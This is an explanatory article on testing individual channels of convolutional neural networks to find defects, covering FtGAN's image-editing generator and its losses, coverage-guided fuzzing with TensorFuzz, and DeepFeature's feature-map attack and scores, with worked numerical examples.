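# Testing individual channels of convolutional neural networks to locate defects

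## Channels, activation levels and the idea of testing them one by one

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a stack of layers, many of which apply small learned filters to the previous layer's output. Engineers use CNNs to read handwritten digits, recognise faces and steer cars. Each filter, together with the grid of values it produces for a given image, makes up a channel, and a large network has thousands of channels. Channel testing is a way of debugging such a network. The tester generates images that drive one channel to unusually high or low values, then checks whether the network's internal computation still resembles its computation on training images. Choi, Son and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks*, which they presented in a special track on safe and robust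 AI at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

### From an image to feature maps

To a computer, a grey image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a smaller grid, the filter (or kernel), across the image. At each position the layer multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one value of the output. An example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a 3×3 image and a 2×2 filter:

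```
image        filter      output
0  1  2      0  1        19  25
3  4  5      2  3        37  43
6  7  8
```

The top-left output value is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The filter fits inside the image at only four positions, so the output is a 2×2 grid, called the feature map. Each value in it is a neuron. In a working network, the layer also adds a constant to every value and then usually applies an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

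The numbers in a filter determine which pattern it responds to. The textbook's second example has a filter of two numbers, 1 and −1 side by side, and a picture six pixels high with a black band down the middle and white on either side. The feature map is 1 along the edge where white changes to black, −1 along the edge where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the picture is turned on its side, every value is 0, because this filter responds only to vertical edges. Training can find such filters, so nobody needs to design them by hand. Starting from random numbers and given only the picture and the desired feature map, the textbook's filter came within a tenth of 1 and −1 after ten rounds of adjustment.

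A real layer has many filters, and its input usually has several grids. A colour image, for example, enters the network as three grids, for red, green and blue. Each filter has one slice for every incoming grid, and the layer adds the results of those slices to produce one feature map per filter. The next layer takes all these feature maps as its input, so filters deeper in the network can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

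### Channel intensity

Choi and colleagues reduce each feature map to a single number, the channel intensity, by adding up the activations of all the channel's neurons for one image. For the 2×2 feature map above, the intensity is 19 + 25 + 37 + 43 = 124. For the edge filter, after a ReLU, it is 6 on the upright picture (a single 1 in each of six rows) and 0 on the picture lying on its side. Without the ReLU, the upright picture would also come out at 0, because the positive and negative edges cancel. Intensity is a rough measure of how much of the channel's pattern an image contains.

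The sum discards all information about position. A flat feature map of four 31s has the same intensity, 124, as the one in the example, whose values rise towards one corner. Choi and colleagues justify using the sum by citing earlier work on image style, in which a channel's mean and variance captured the style and attributes of a picture. For feature maps of a fixed size, the sum is the mean multiplied by the number of neurons, so intensity preserves the information in the mean but not the variance.

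A test requests a different channel intensity from the one a real image produces. In most of their experiments, Choi and colleagues generated the test image from a real image, called the seed image, and requested between 0.33 and 3 times the intensity that the seed image produced in the channel. This multiple is the intensity factor. If a seed image gave the toy channel its value of 124, the requests would range from about 41 to 372.

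Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* cautions against assuming that each channel stores one attribute, such as hair colour. Training makes the channels of a layer useful jointly, so the network may represent an edge, for example, by a particular mixture of channels. A name like "hair-colour channel" is therefore safe only as shorthand for a channel whose intensity rises and falls with hair colour. Testing channels one by one might also miss a fault that is spread thinly over many channels, since each of them could look normal.

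### Defects that test accuracy does not reveal

Choi and colleagues define a defect as an unintended output that arises because a channel behaves deviantly at a high or low activation level. A wrong answer alone does not meet this definition. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, carefully chosen pixel changes, can cause a network to give a wrong answer without any one channel being at an extreme level. To decide whether an output is unintended, a person also has to judge what the network should have answered.

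Their leading example is a face recogniser with corrupted training data. Suppose that every training photograph of a person with green hair is labelled with the same individual's name. The network learns this false rule along with the true ones. It recognises people with brown or black hair correctly, and a channel that responds to green hair has low intensity on nearly all of their photographs. When that channel's intensity rises, the network outputs that individual's name, whoever is in the picture. Choi and colleagues trained face recognisers with this fault, and others with pale skin in place of green hair.

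Ordinary test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that the developers held back from training. It misses the green-hair fault because hardly any of those images show green hair. In the same study, Choi and colleagues trained one digit classifier to answer "0" to any digit with thickened strokes and another to do so for digits with swollen strokes. Both were 99% accurate on normal digits, but accuracy fell to 2% on thickened digits and 1% on swollen ones. If one test image in a thousand had thickened strokes, the first network's overall accuracy would fall only from 99% to about 98.9%, which no developer would notice. If the corruption also reached the test set's labels, the network's false answers would match the false labels, and the fault would raise the measured accuracy.

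A developer who already suspected that green hair was the problem could collect photographs of it and find the fault in minutes. Finding the fault is harder without knowing which attribute to look for, so Choi and colleagues turned to software engineering for a method.

### Two ideas from software engineering

Unit testing means checking the parts of a program separately. A programmer runs a single function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Good unit tests include extreme inputs, because faults are more common there. Some tools, for example, search systematically for array index values that make a program write outside its allotted memory. Choi and colleagues regard channels as similar "to some extent" to functions and modules, since both are logical units of a larger system. Driving a channel to three times its normal intensity corresponds to testing a function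 with an extreme input.

The other idea applies when nobody has written down what correct behaviour is. In 2001 Engler, Chen and colleagues argued in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that the main obstacle to finding errors in a large program is knowing which rules it must obey, and they extracted the rules from the code itself. Some errors are contradictions. For example, code in the Linux operating system tested whether a pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, and then used the pointer in the branch where it was null. Other rules have only statistical support. If a call to a locking function comes with a matching call to unlock in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception probably a mistake, but a pairing that occurs only once is probably a coincidence. Engler and colleagues ranked the suspected errors by this kind of evidence so that a programmer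 could start at the top of the list and stop when most of the entries were coincidences. They found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that observes a program as it runs, unlike tools that read code without running it. Daikon reports likely invariants, properties that hold at a given point in the program, such as a variable never being zero, staying within a range, or being a linear function of another variable. It starts with a stock of such hypotheses and discards each one that a run violates.

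Channel testing is closer to Daikon, because it too derives its rules from runs. The tester records how the intensities of pairs of channels rise and fall together on training images, then looks for generated images on which these relations no longer hold. Engler and colleagues objected that Daikon learns only from the behaviour that the available inputs trigger, and the same objection applies to channel testing. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their generator can vary only attributes that occur in the dataset it learned from, so it cannot reveal a fault tied to green hair if the data contain no green hair.

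The analogy is weakest on specification. A function usually has a stated purpose, if only in its name and a one-line comment, and a unit test compares results with that purpose. A channel has no stated purpose, because training adjusted the numbers in its filter to reduce the error of the whole network, and no one decided what its intensity should be for a face with green hair. In program code, common practice is also evidence of what the programmers meant, so 999 cases that agree are evidence that the one exception is a mistake. The regularities inside a network reflect its training data, including any errors in that data. In the green-hair example, the fault is a regularity of the corrupted data. A deviation from the usual pattern of computation is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the tester still has to decide whether anything is wrong.

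Channels are also hard to isolate. A programmer can call one function by itself with any argument, but a channel deep in a network receives its input from all the layers before it. If a tester alters an image to change that channel's activation, the activations of other channels change too.

### Random mutation and its limits

Before Choi and colleagues, the best-known software testing method applied to neural networks was coverage-guided fuzzing. A fuzzer makes random changes to a program's inputs and runs the program on them. It keeps the inputs that reach new "coverage", for example lines of code that no earlier input had reached, and uses them as starting points for further changes. Fuzzers have found many serious errors in ordinary software, but line coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the network performs much the same sequence of multiplications for every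 image. Sun, Huang and colleagues likewise observed in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the flow of control does not represent what the network learned in training.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) tracks a network's activations, the values its neurons take, instead of lines of code. The program starts with a collection of valid inputs. It repeatedly picks one, favouring recent additions, and adds white noise, a small random change to every pixel. It then runs the network on the altered image, records a vector of activations and finds the most similar vector already on record. If the distance between the two exceeds a set threshold, the network has entered a new state, and the program adds the image to the collection. The threshold is necessary because almost every image yields a vector that is new in some decimal place. The program also checks each image against an objective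 the tester specifies, such as "the output is not a valid number", and saves the images that meet it.

The loop works well for the faults that Odena and Goodfellow designed it to find. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe numerical formula. It reached 98% accuracy on held-out digits, and no image in the dataset triggered a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an image that did in each of ten runs, while random search without the coverage rule found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. They also compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers less precisely. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but the fuzzer made them disagree on about 70% of the images it tried by changing those images slightly. *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) later applied the approach to faulty training code in popular public repositories. Researchers continue to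 develop fuzzers, as in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

White noise is a poor way to probe learned features, however, as the toy filter shows. Adding 1 to every pixel of the 3×3 image raises each of the four neurons by 6 and the channel intensity from 124 to 148. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 1 at random, the intensity typically changes by about 10, and it falls as often as it rises. The gap widens with image size, because the effect of a uniform change is proportional to the number of pixels, while that of a random change is proportional only to its square root. Independent noise almost never produces green hair or thick strokes, which are coordinated changes over many neighbouring pixels. This arithmetic is only a guide for deeper layers, which are not linear, and TensorFuzz can build up noise over successive rounds.

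Measurements by Choi and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the networks they tested, TensorFuzz covered less than 35% of the channels, where covering a channel means pushing its intensity above the highest value on the training data. On the corrupted face recognisers, it produced noisy images that the networks misidentified, but not as the person whom the planted rule favoured, so it missed the fault. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, who tested TensorFuzz on a task it was not built for. A tester could set it to search for images identified as the favoured person, but only after learning who that person was.

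### The steps of channel testing

Choi and colleagues replace the random noise with images in which one chosen channel changes, and they replace the tester's stated objective with a comparison against training data. The procedure runs in this order:

1. Select the channels. Testing all of them would take too long, so an algorithm picks a small set whose intensities correlate with those of the others. Choi and colleagues picked 20 channels in each of the faulty digit classifiers and 40 or 60 in the larger face recognisers.
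2. Generate the images. For each selected channel the tester trains FtGAN, a generative network that edits a seed image until the channel reaches roughly the requested intensity.
3. Score the results. For each class of image, such as one digit or one person, a program measures how far the correlations between channel intensities on the generated images differ from those on training images of the same class. It ranks the channels and classes by this difference and marks the images that changed the network's answer.
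4. Inspect the top of the ranking. In the experiments with planted faults Choi and colleagues examined the five highest-ranked channels by eye. They looked for a visible attribute that varied with the intensity and for wrong answers that gathered on a single class. In the green-hair case, the telltale sign would be a series of different faces whose hair turns greener as the intensity rises, and to which the network gives the same name more and more often.

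## Generating images that raise or lower one channel

Choi and colleagues built FtGAN, which edits the seed images, by extending the generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design for generating images.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a real one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two, adjusting the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to make the discriminator err more often. With G for the generator, D for the discriminator, x for a real image, z for the random numbers and E for an average, the contest is

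```
min over G, max over D of   E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]
```

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the contest has a single solution, in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. This proof does not cover practical networks. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the poor generated images with near certainty, and the formula then provides almost no information for improving the generator. If the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it can also collapse and produce the same image from many different random inputs.

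### From seed image to edited image

FtGAN's generator starts from a seed image x instead of random numbers. It takes x and a requested intensity I and produces an edited image x′. An encoder, which Choi and colleagues treat as optional, compresses x into a code, and a decoder builds x′ from that code and I. T_c(x) is the intensity of channel c when the target network T processes x. The aim is for T_c(x′) to be close to I, where I = T_c(x) × (1 + r) and 1 + r is the intensity factor.

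One round of training runs as follows:

1. The training program takes a real image x and runs the target network on it to measure T_c(x).
2. It draws a random intensity factor and multiplies T_c(x) by it to get the request I.
3. The generator produces x′ from x and I.
4. The target network processes x′, and the program records the intensity of channel c and of every other channel in the same layer.
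5. The discriminator gives x′ a score for realism and also estimates the intensity of channel c from the picture alone.
6. The program combines these measurements into losses, numbers that training should make small, and adjusts the generator and the discriminator accordingly. The target network stays as it is, since it is the object under test.

FtGAN needs no human labels because its only labels are channel intensities, which the target network computes whenever it processes an image. Other editors that researchers use to test networks change named attributes, and people have to label photographs with those attributes before an editor can learn them. The editor in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023), for example, changes attributes of faces such as bangs, eyeglasses, pale skin and smiling. The drawback of FtGAN's approach is that testers don't know what raising a given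 channel will do to a picture until they look at the results.

Because the request is a multiple of the seed's intensity, the same factor can be mild for one seed and extreme for another. Suppose that a channel never exceeds 100 on the training data. A seed with intensity 10 and a factor of 3 gives a request of 30, well within the training range, while a seed with intensity 80 and a factor of 1.5 gives 120, which is outside it. A seed on which the channel is at zero cannot test the channel, because every multiple of zero is zero. This matters for a channel that responds to something rare, such as green hair, since its intensity is low on most seeds.

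### The adversarial loss

FtGAN has four losses, and the first of them keeps the images realistic:

```
L_adv = E[ D_img(x) ] − E[ D_img(x′) ]
```

D_img is the part of the discriminator that scores realism. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between the average scores of real and edited images, and the generator to close it. The formula comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which replaced the original GAN's probabilities with the earth-mover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

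A one-dimensional example shows the advantage of the earth-mover distance. Suppose every real image is the number 0 and every generated image is the number 5. The earth-mover distance is then 5, and it would be 50 if every generated image were the number 50, so it falls steadily as the generator gets closer. The quantity behind the original GAN doesn't reflect this improvement, because it is the same whenever the real and generated images do not overlap.

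The gap in scores estimates this distance only if the scores cannot change too fast from one image to a similar one. Without that limit the discriminator could widen the gap tenfold just by multiplying all its scores by ten. The limit is called a Lipschitz constraint, and as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it makes differences in score reflect geometric distance and not an arbitrary scale. The first Wasserstein GANs enforced it by clipping every weight of the discriminator to a fixed interval. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushed the discriminator towards overly simple functions and made the training signal vanish or explode. They proposed a gradient penalty instead:

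```
GP = E[ ( ‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1 )² ]
```

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the slope of the score at that point, so the penalty grows as the slope moves away from 1. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs, once with the original GAN loss and once with their new loss. They counted a run as successful if its images passed a threshold on the inception score, a standard measure of image quality. At a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the new loss, 42 with both losses, 11 with neither, and none only with the original loss. This stability is useful for channel testing because the tester has to train a separate generator for each channel and cannot closely supervise them all.

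With this loss, the output of D_img is a score that can take any value, although Choi and colleagues describe it as the probability that an image is real. Gulrajani and colleagues call such a network a critic because it is not trained to classify. Describing the score as a probability does not affect the method, but a D_img value of 0.9 does not mean 90% confidence that an image is natural.

Realism also matters because a generator trained only to satisfy the target network could do so with noise, as adversarial examples do. *AttGAN* (2017) demonstrates this problem with a face editor that learns from labelled attributes and trains against a classifier that checks whether the requested attribute is present. Without the adversarial loss, the classifier still detected the attribute in the edited faces because of noise in the images, but the attribute was not visible. FtGAN uses the target network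 in place of that classifier, so without an adversarial loss, a request for more of the green-hair channel might produce the same brown hair with added noise.

### The channel intensity loss

The second loss compares the edited image with the request, using the target network's own measurements:

```
L_int = |T_c(x′) − I|  +  average over the layer's other channels c′ of |T_c′(x′) − T_c′(x)|
```

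The first part is the distance between the intensity reached and the intensity requested. The second is the average distance of the layer's other channels from their values on the seed image.

Suppose a layer has three channels and the chosen channel has intensity 40 on the seed image. With a factor of 1.5, the target is 60. If the edited image brings the channel to 55 and changes the other two channels by 2 and 4, the loss is |55 − 60| + (2 + 4)/2 = 5 + 3 = 8. A generator that returned the seed unchanged would have a loss of 20, all from the first term. A generator that reached exactly 60 but changed both other channels by 10 would have a loss of 10, which is worse than the loss of 8 for the edit that fell short by 5.

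In a large layer, the average can hide large side effects. If a layer has 256 channels and five besides the chosen one each move by 20 while the rest stay still, the second part of the loss is only 5 × 20 / 255, or about 0.4, which is less than the penalty for missing the request by one unit. The loss therefore penalizes edits that disturb the whole layer, but penalizes only slightly those that move a few other channels along with the chosen one. It also doesn't include channels in other layers, so those can change freely.

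### The regression and reconstruction losses

The third loss uses a second branch of the discriminator, the auxiliary regressor. It looks at an image and estimates how intense channel c would be, without access to the target network's computation. Its estimate is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the image. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the loss for an intensity I is

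```
−log Q = ½ log(2πσ²) + ½ ( (I − μ) / σ )²
```

On real images, Choi and colleagues set I to the true intensity and use the loss to train the regressor. On edited images, they set I to the requested intensity and use the loss to train the generator. Suppose the requested intensity is 60 and the regressor estimates 55 for the edited image, with a standard deviation of 5. The loss is 2.53 + 0.5 = 3.03. An estimate of 45 with the same standard deviation raises it to 7.03. With a standard deviation of 10, the two losses are 3.35 and 4.35. A larger standard deviation therefore raises the loss slightly when the estimate is nearly right and lowers it much more when the estimate is wrong, so the loss trains the regressor to give standard deviations that reflect its likely error.

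The target network already measures the intensity exactly, and the only reason Choi and colleagues give for this loss is that they want a realistic image with the intended intensity. The loss may help because the regressor learns what real images with high or low intensity look like, so noise that happens to excite the target network need not affect the regressor in the same way. However, the regressor is trained only on real images, so it has to extrapolate for intensities higher than any in the training data. Choi and colleagues report no experiment in which they remove one loss at a time, so how much each loss contributes to FtGAN is unknown.

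The fourth loss, which Choi and colleagues took from AttGAN, preserves the rest of the picture:

```
L_rec = E[ ‖x − G(x, T_c(x))‖₁ ]
```

The reconstruction loss adds up the pixel differences between the seed image and the generator's output when the requested intensity is the one the seed already has, an intensity factor of 1. A generator with a low reconstruction loss leaves an image alone when no change is needed. AttGAN also tests removing this loss, and concludes from the results that it is vital for keeping the details that an edit should not change. The loss also guards against the collapse that Goodfellow and colleagues described, since a generator that produced the same face for every seed would reconstruct nearly all of them badly.

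For any factor other than 1, no loss compares the pixels of x′ with those of x, because the generator could not turn hair green if it had to reproduce every pixel. A face generated at factor 3 may therefore no longer show the same person. This matters when testing a face recogniser, because a changed answer is a fault only if the person is still the same. The tester has to judge this by eye.

### Combining the losses

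The generator's training minimises a weighted sum of all four losses. The discriminator's training minimises a sum of three terms: the adversarial loss with its sign reversed, the regression loss on real images, and the gradient penalty. Choi and colleagues published these weights:

| Term | Network it trains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | generator and discriminator | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | discriminator | 1 |
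| Reconstruction loss | generator | 100 |
| Regression loss | generator (edited images), discriminator (real images) | 5 |
| Channel intensity loss | generator | varies by dataset; 0.5 for CelebA |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled facial attributes. Choi and colleagues chose the weights to bring the terms to the same order of magnitude, so the weight of 100 on reconstruction does not mean that it matters a hundred times as much as realism. If the program averages pixel differences on a scale from 0 to 1, as the size of the weight suggests, a typical difference of 0.03 contributes 3 to the total. The intensity loss of 8 from the example above would contribute 4. The weight of the intensity loss probably has to vary because intensities are sums over whole feature maps, whose size and typical values differ between networks. Someone who applies FtGAN to a new network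 will probably have to search for a suitable value.

The gradient penalty has a tenth of the weight that Gulrajani and colleagues used in all their experiments. A smaller weight enforces the limit on the discriminator's slope more loosely. Choi and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

### How closely the images follow the request

To measure how well FtGAN controls a channel, Choi and colleagues trained it for randomly selected channels of four networks, covering two kinds of digit data and two of face data. They used held-out images as seeds, requested 0.33 to 3 times each seed's intensity, and plotted the channel's resulting intensity in the target network. For both digits and faces, the resulting intensity tracked the requested one. In one sample image, the channels most strongly correlated with the chosen channel changed with it, while the rest barely changed.

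This is good evidence that requests steer the channel in the right direction, but weaker evidence of precision, because Choi and colleagues describe the match in words and plots without stating an average error. Imprecision does limited harm, since a tester can run the target network on every generated image and record the channel's actual intensity. Side effects on other channels are harder to correct afterwards, and the evidence that they are small comes from a single seed image.

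Correlated channels will move together to some extent if the images are to look natural. Two channels that both respond to green will both rise when a person's hair turns green, and an image that raised one while holding the other still would have to be unusual in some way. The intensity loss and the adversarial loss therefore conflict. Choi and colleagues regard the shared movement as an advantage, because it tests the correlated channels along with the chosen one. But when such an image reveals a fault, the fault could belong to any channel in the group.

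In several tests on networks with planted defects, Choi and colleagues went beyond their stated range of 0.33 to 3 times the seed's intensity. The widest range was 0.4 to 4.5 for the digit classifiers and one face recogniser. The upper limit rose to 6 for two other face recognisers and to 8 for the one with the pale-skin fault, where most of the wrong answers appeared only after they extended the range past 5. They do not say whether they retrained FtGAN for the larger requests, and if they did not, the generator was extrapolating. Their plots of measured control stop at 3, so they do not show whether a request for 8 produced anything like eight times the seed's intensity. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* avoids this uncertainty by confining every attribute to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the editor's input valid. That limit would be awkward in channel testing, which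 aims to reach levels that ordinary images do not.

### What the edits look like

Some channels control features that people can name. In a network that Choi and colleagues trained to detect facial attributes in CelebA, raising or lowering one channel changed hair colour. Other channels changed the colour of the face, its apparent age, or a mask-like pattern over it. In a network that identifies people, the recognisable edits included a red nose, make-up and pale skin. In a public network for autonomous driving, some channels faded the line in the centre of the road or altered the road's texture, and others shifted the colour tone of the whole scene. The edits were gradual, and the same channel changed different seed images in similar ways. This consistency suggests that FtGAN's edits reflect something the channel responds to rather than changes specific to each image.

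Other channels gave edits that nobody could name. Two of the illustrated channels in the driving network added a grid or a pattern of crosses to the road scene, and one channel in a faulty face recogniser also produced grids. At least two explanations are possible. The channel may respond to a fine texture that has no everyday name, in which case the grid is an accurate picture of it. Or the generator may have produced a pattern that excites the channel without resembling anything in the data, much as AttGAN's noise satisfied its classifier, and the adversarial loss was too weak to prevent it. Choi and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations. A tester could start by checking whether real images that contain such a texture also raise the channel.

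Choi and colleagues chose the names by looking at the images and judging what they showed. For example, they called two different channels of one face recogniser "pale-skin" channels. This informality is tolerable for finding faults, because the tester uses the name only to decide where to look next.

### Only attributes in the training data

FtGAN can vary only attributes present in its training images, partly because of the adversarial loss. If no training photograph shows green hair, training the discriminator lowers the score of faces with green hair, because they differ from the real images. The generator also has no examples from which to learn the colour's texture and extent. The attribute must also correlate with one of the channels that the tester selected.

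How much this limits the method depends on where a fault comes from. The method can find faults caused by wrong labels, because the mislabelled pictures are in the training data and show the attribute. All the defects that Choi and colleagues planted are of this type. Faults caused by gaps in the data can't be found this way. If a driving network's training pictures contain no snow, a generator trained on the same pictures cannot produce a snowy road, even though snow may be what makes the network fail.

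However, the four losses do not require the generator to learn from the target network's own training set. The target network produces channel activations for any image of the right size, and the images need no labels. A tester could therefore train FtGAN on a broader collection that includes images of snow or green hair. Choi and colleagues do not report trying this, and a broader collection would probably make realistic editing harder.

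Even well-represented attributes can be difficult to edit. In *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, most edits to faces looked correct, but making a long-haired person bald remained difficult because the generator must remove a large part of the picture and fill in what was behind it. Tests that rely on a generator that handles colour and texture well may therefore still miss faults that depend on a change of shape.

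Choi and colleagues reply that testing is always opportunistic and that tools for ordinary programs have similar limits. This is a fair defence of using FtGAN to find faults, but it does not justify concluding that a network is free of faults when FtGAN finds none.

### The cost of one generator per channel

Each channel needs its own trained instance of FtGAN. To shorten training, Choi and colleagues first pre-train a general instance that produces realistic images without reference to the target network, then fine-tune a copy for each channel by adding the intensity loss. Fine-tuning takes less than a quarter as long as pre-training. On a single Nvidia Titan XP graphics card, it took ten minutes per channel for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and an hour per channel for CelebA.

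At those rates, twenty channels take a little over three hours for SVHN and twenty hours for CelebA. Pre-training, which is done only once, adds more than forty minutes for SVHN and more than four hours for CelebA. At an hour each, a thousand channels would take six weeks on the same card. Current hardware would shorten these times, as would running channels on separate cards, but larger networks and images would lengthen them.

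Once trained, the generator produces each test image in a single pass, so it is practical to make large numbers of them. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues generated 2,000 images per channel. They excluded a competing method from that experiment because it took more than a few seconds per image. Methods that follow gradients to a suitable image need no generator of their own, but they must run a new search for every image.

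Each FtGAN instance belongs to one channel of one trained network. If developers retrain the network, the channel with the same number may respond to a different pattern, so the tester has to fine-tune again. By contrast, a programmer writes a unit test for ordinary software once and reruns it after every change. Choi and colleagues put the code for a prototype in a public repository.

### Testing two channels together

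Some faults might appear only when two channels are high at the same time. To test for these, Choi and colleagues chain two instances of FtGAN. The first edits the seed image to change one channel, and the second edits the resulting image to change another. Earlier researchers had chained GANs similarly to produce high-resolution images and to alter poses and facial expressions.

Choi and colleagues tried this on AlexNet-SW, their name for the digit classifier that labels swollen digits as "0". They took pairs from the five channels with the highest unexpectedness scores. The pair they illustrate is channel 234 in the fourth convolutional layer, which they had linked to swollen strokes, and channel 359 in the third. They compared images generated with a factor of 1.5 on both channels against images generated with a factor of 1.5 or 2.25 on only one of them. The comparison is sensible because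 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5, so at 2.25 the single channel receives the whole increase that the pair shares.

For some seed digits, raising both channels made the strokes swell more visibly and led the classifier to make more mistakes. The images combined the changes that each channel produced alone. Raising one channel to 2.25 tended to add noise instead. Two moderate edits may therefore strengthen an attribute better than one large edit, at least when both channels respond to it. The noise at 2.25 is also a reason to be cautious about the tests with factors of 6 and 8, although those used different networks and datasets.

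Choi and colleagues show example images but do not count mistakes across a test set, and they call for further study. A weakness of the procedure is that the second edit's intensity loss restrains only the channels in its own layer. Channels 234 and 359 are in different layers, so that loss does not keep the first channel at the level set by the first edit, and applying the edits in the opposite order could give a different image. Measuring both channels on the final image would reveal any such drift.

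Chaining requires no new training once the single-channel instances exist, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five channels form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. At 2,000 images per pair, twenty channels would yield 380,000 images, too many to inspect without a score to rank them.

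## Other ways of driving a single channel or neuron

FtGAN needs a separately trained generator for every channel. To avoid this training, a tester can alter an image's pixels directly or start by overwriting a value inside the network. Each method lacks something that FtGAN's losses provide, either control over the activation level or realistic changes to the image.

### Gradient attacks on one feature map

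Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, alter pixels with a tool called DeepFeature. It relies on gradients, the rates at which some measured quantity changes as each pixel becomes brighter. A program can compute the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. The attack on a feature map runs as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the seed image x to obtain x′.
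2. Run the network on both images and compute the squared distance between the two versions of the map, which is the sum of the squared differences at every position.
3. For each pixel of x′, use the gradient to find out whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the distance, and move the pixel one small step that way.
4. Cut back any pixel that has moved further than a limit ε from its original value or has left the valid brightness range.
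5. Repeat from step 2.

Without the noise in step 1, the distance and its gradient would both start at zero and the attack could not begin. In the standard setting, the attack repeats seven times, with steps of 1/255 of the brightness range and a limit of 4/255, or about 1.6%. To a person, the result looks almost identical to the seed.

The tester cannot use this attack to set a particular activation level, or even to choose between a rise and a fall, because any change in the map's values increases the distance. The toy feature map has the values 19, 25, 37 and 43, and its intensity is 124. An edit that changed all four values to 31 would leave the intensity at 124 but produce a squared distance of 12² + 6² + 6² + 12² = 360. Adding 1 to every pixel of the toy image raises the intensity by 24 but produces a squared distance of only 4 × 6² = 144. DeepFeature would rank the first edit higher,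 although a test of channel intensity would not detect it.

The limit on pixel changes also keeps first-layer channels away from extreme levels. A neuron of the toy filter adds up four pixels with weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 its value lies between 0 and 6. If no pixel changes by more than 4/255, the neuron changes by at most 6 × 4/255, or about 0.09, which is 1.6% of its range. FtGAN, by contrast, sets target intensities of up to three times the seed's. Deeper layers can amplify small changes, so the attack may move deeper channels further, but Huang and colleagues do not report the levels it reaches.

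### Two scores for each map

Huang and colleagues use the attack to give every feature map an attack score, the share of the network's correct answers that the attack destroys:

```
attack score of map c  =  1 − (correct answers on attacked images) / (correct answers on original images)
```

Computing the attack score requires labelled images. For unlabelled ones they propose a second measure, the vulnerability score, which compares the map on each image x with the map on an altered copy x′ and takes the average over all N images:

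```
vulnerability score of map c  =  (1/N) × sum over images of ‖ map c for x − map c for x′ ‖²
```

The altered copies can come from the attack or from ordinary edits. In most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues shifted, rotated, rescaled, sheared or blurred the images, or changed their contrast or brightness.

They illustrate both scores on LeNet-5, a small classifier with six feature maps in its first layer, which they trained on the SVHN house numbers. The attack scores below come from seven-step attacks, and the vulnerability scores from the first of four mutation settings:

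| Feature map | Attack score | Vulnerability score (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.73% | 4.88 |
| 2 | 44.09% | 1.89 |
| 3 | 3.72% | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 60.98% | 2.39 |
| 5 | 42.42% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 66.07% | 3.16 |

The network's ordinary accuracy is 84.17%. The attack through map 1 would lower it to about 26%, and the attack through map 3 to about 81%. Longer attacks made little difference, since twenty steps through map 1 gave a score of 67.72%. The two scores rank the six maps in the same order, which supports using the vulnerability score when no labels are available.

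Huang and colleagues conclude that map 3 is the most robust of the six and that developers should strengthen maps 1 and 6. However, the vulnerability score is not adjusted for how large a map's values normally are. If one map's values are a hundred times smaller than another's, the same relative disturbance gives it a score ten thousand times lower. The scores of maps 1 and 3 differ by almost exactly that factor, while those of the other five maps are within a factor of three of one another. Map 3 may therefore simply be inactive, with values at or near zero on nearly every image. This would also explain its low attack score, since the attack would have hardly any gradient to follow and would add little more than its initial noise. Dividing each map's score by the variance of its values on ordinary images would help distinguish a robust map from an inactive one.

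A high attack score is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show that map 1 causes the wrong answers. The attack maximises the change in one map but, unlike FtGAN's channel intensity loss, does nothing to hold the others still. All six first-layer maps process the same altered image, so when the network fails, any of them may have contributed to the error. The score therefore measures how harmful it is to perturb an image in the way that disturbs map 1 most.

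### Selecting images that the network gets wrong

Huang and colleagues mainly use the scores to decide which unlabelled images are worth labelling. The program finds the five maps with the highest vulnerability scores. For each image, it adds up how strongly those maps respond to an edited copy, and it selects the images with the largest totals. The fault detection rate is the share of selected images that the network misclassifies.

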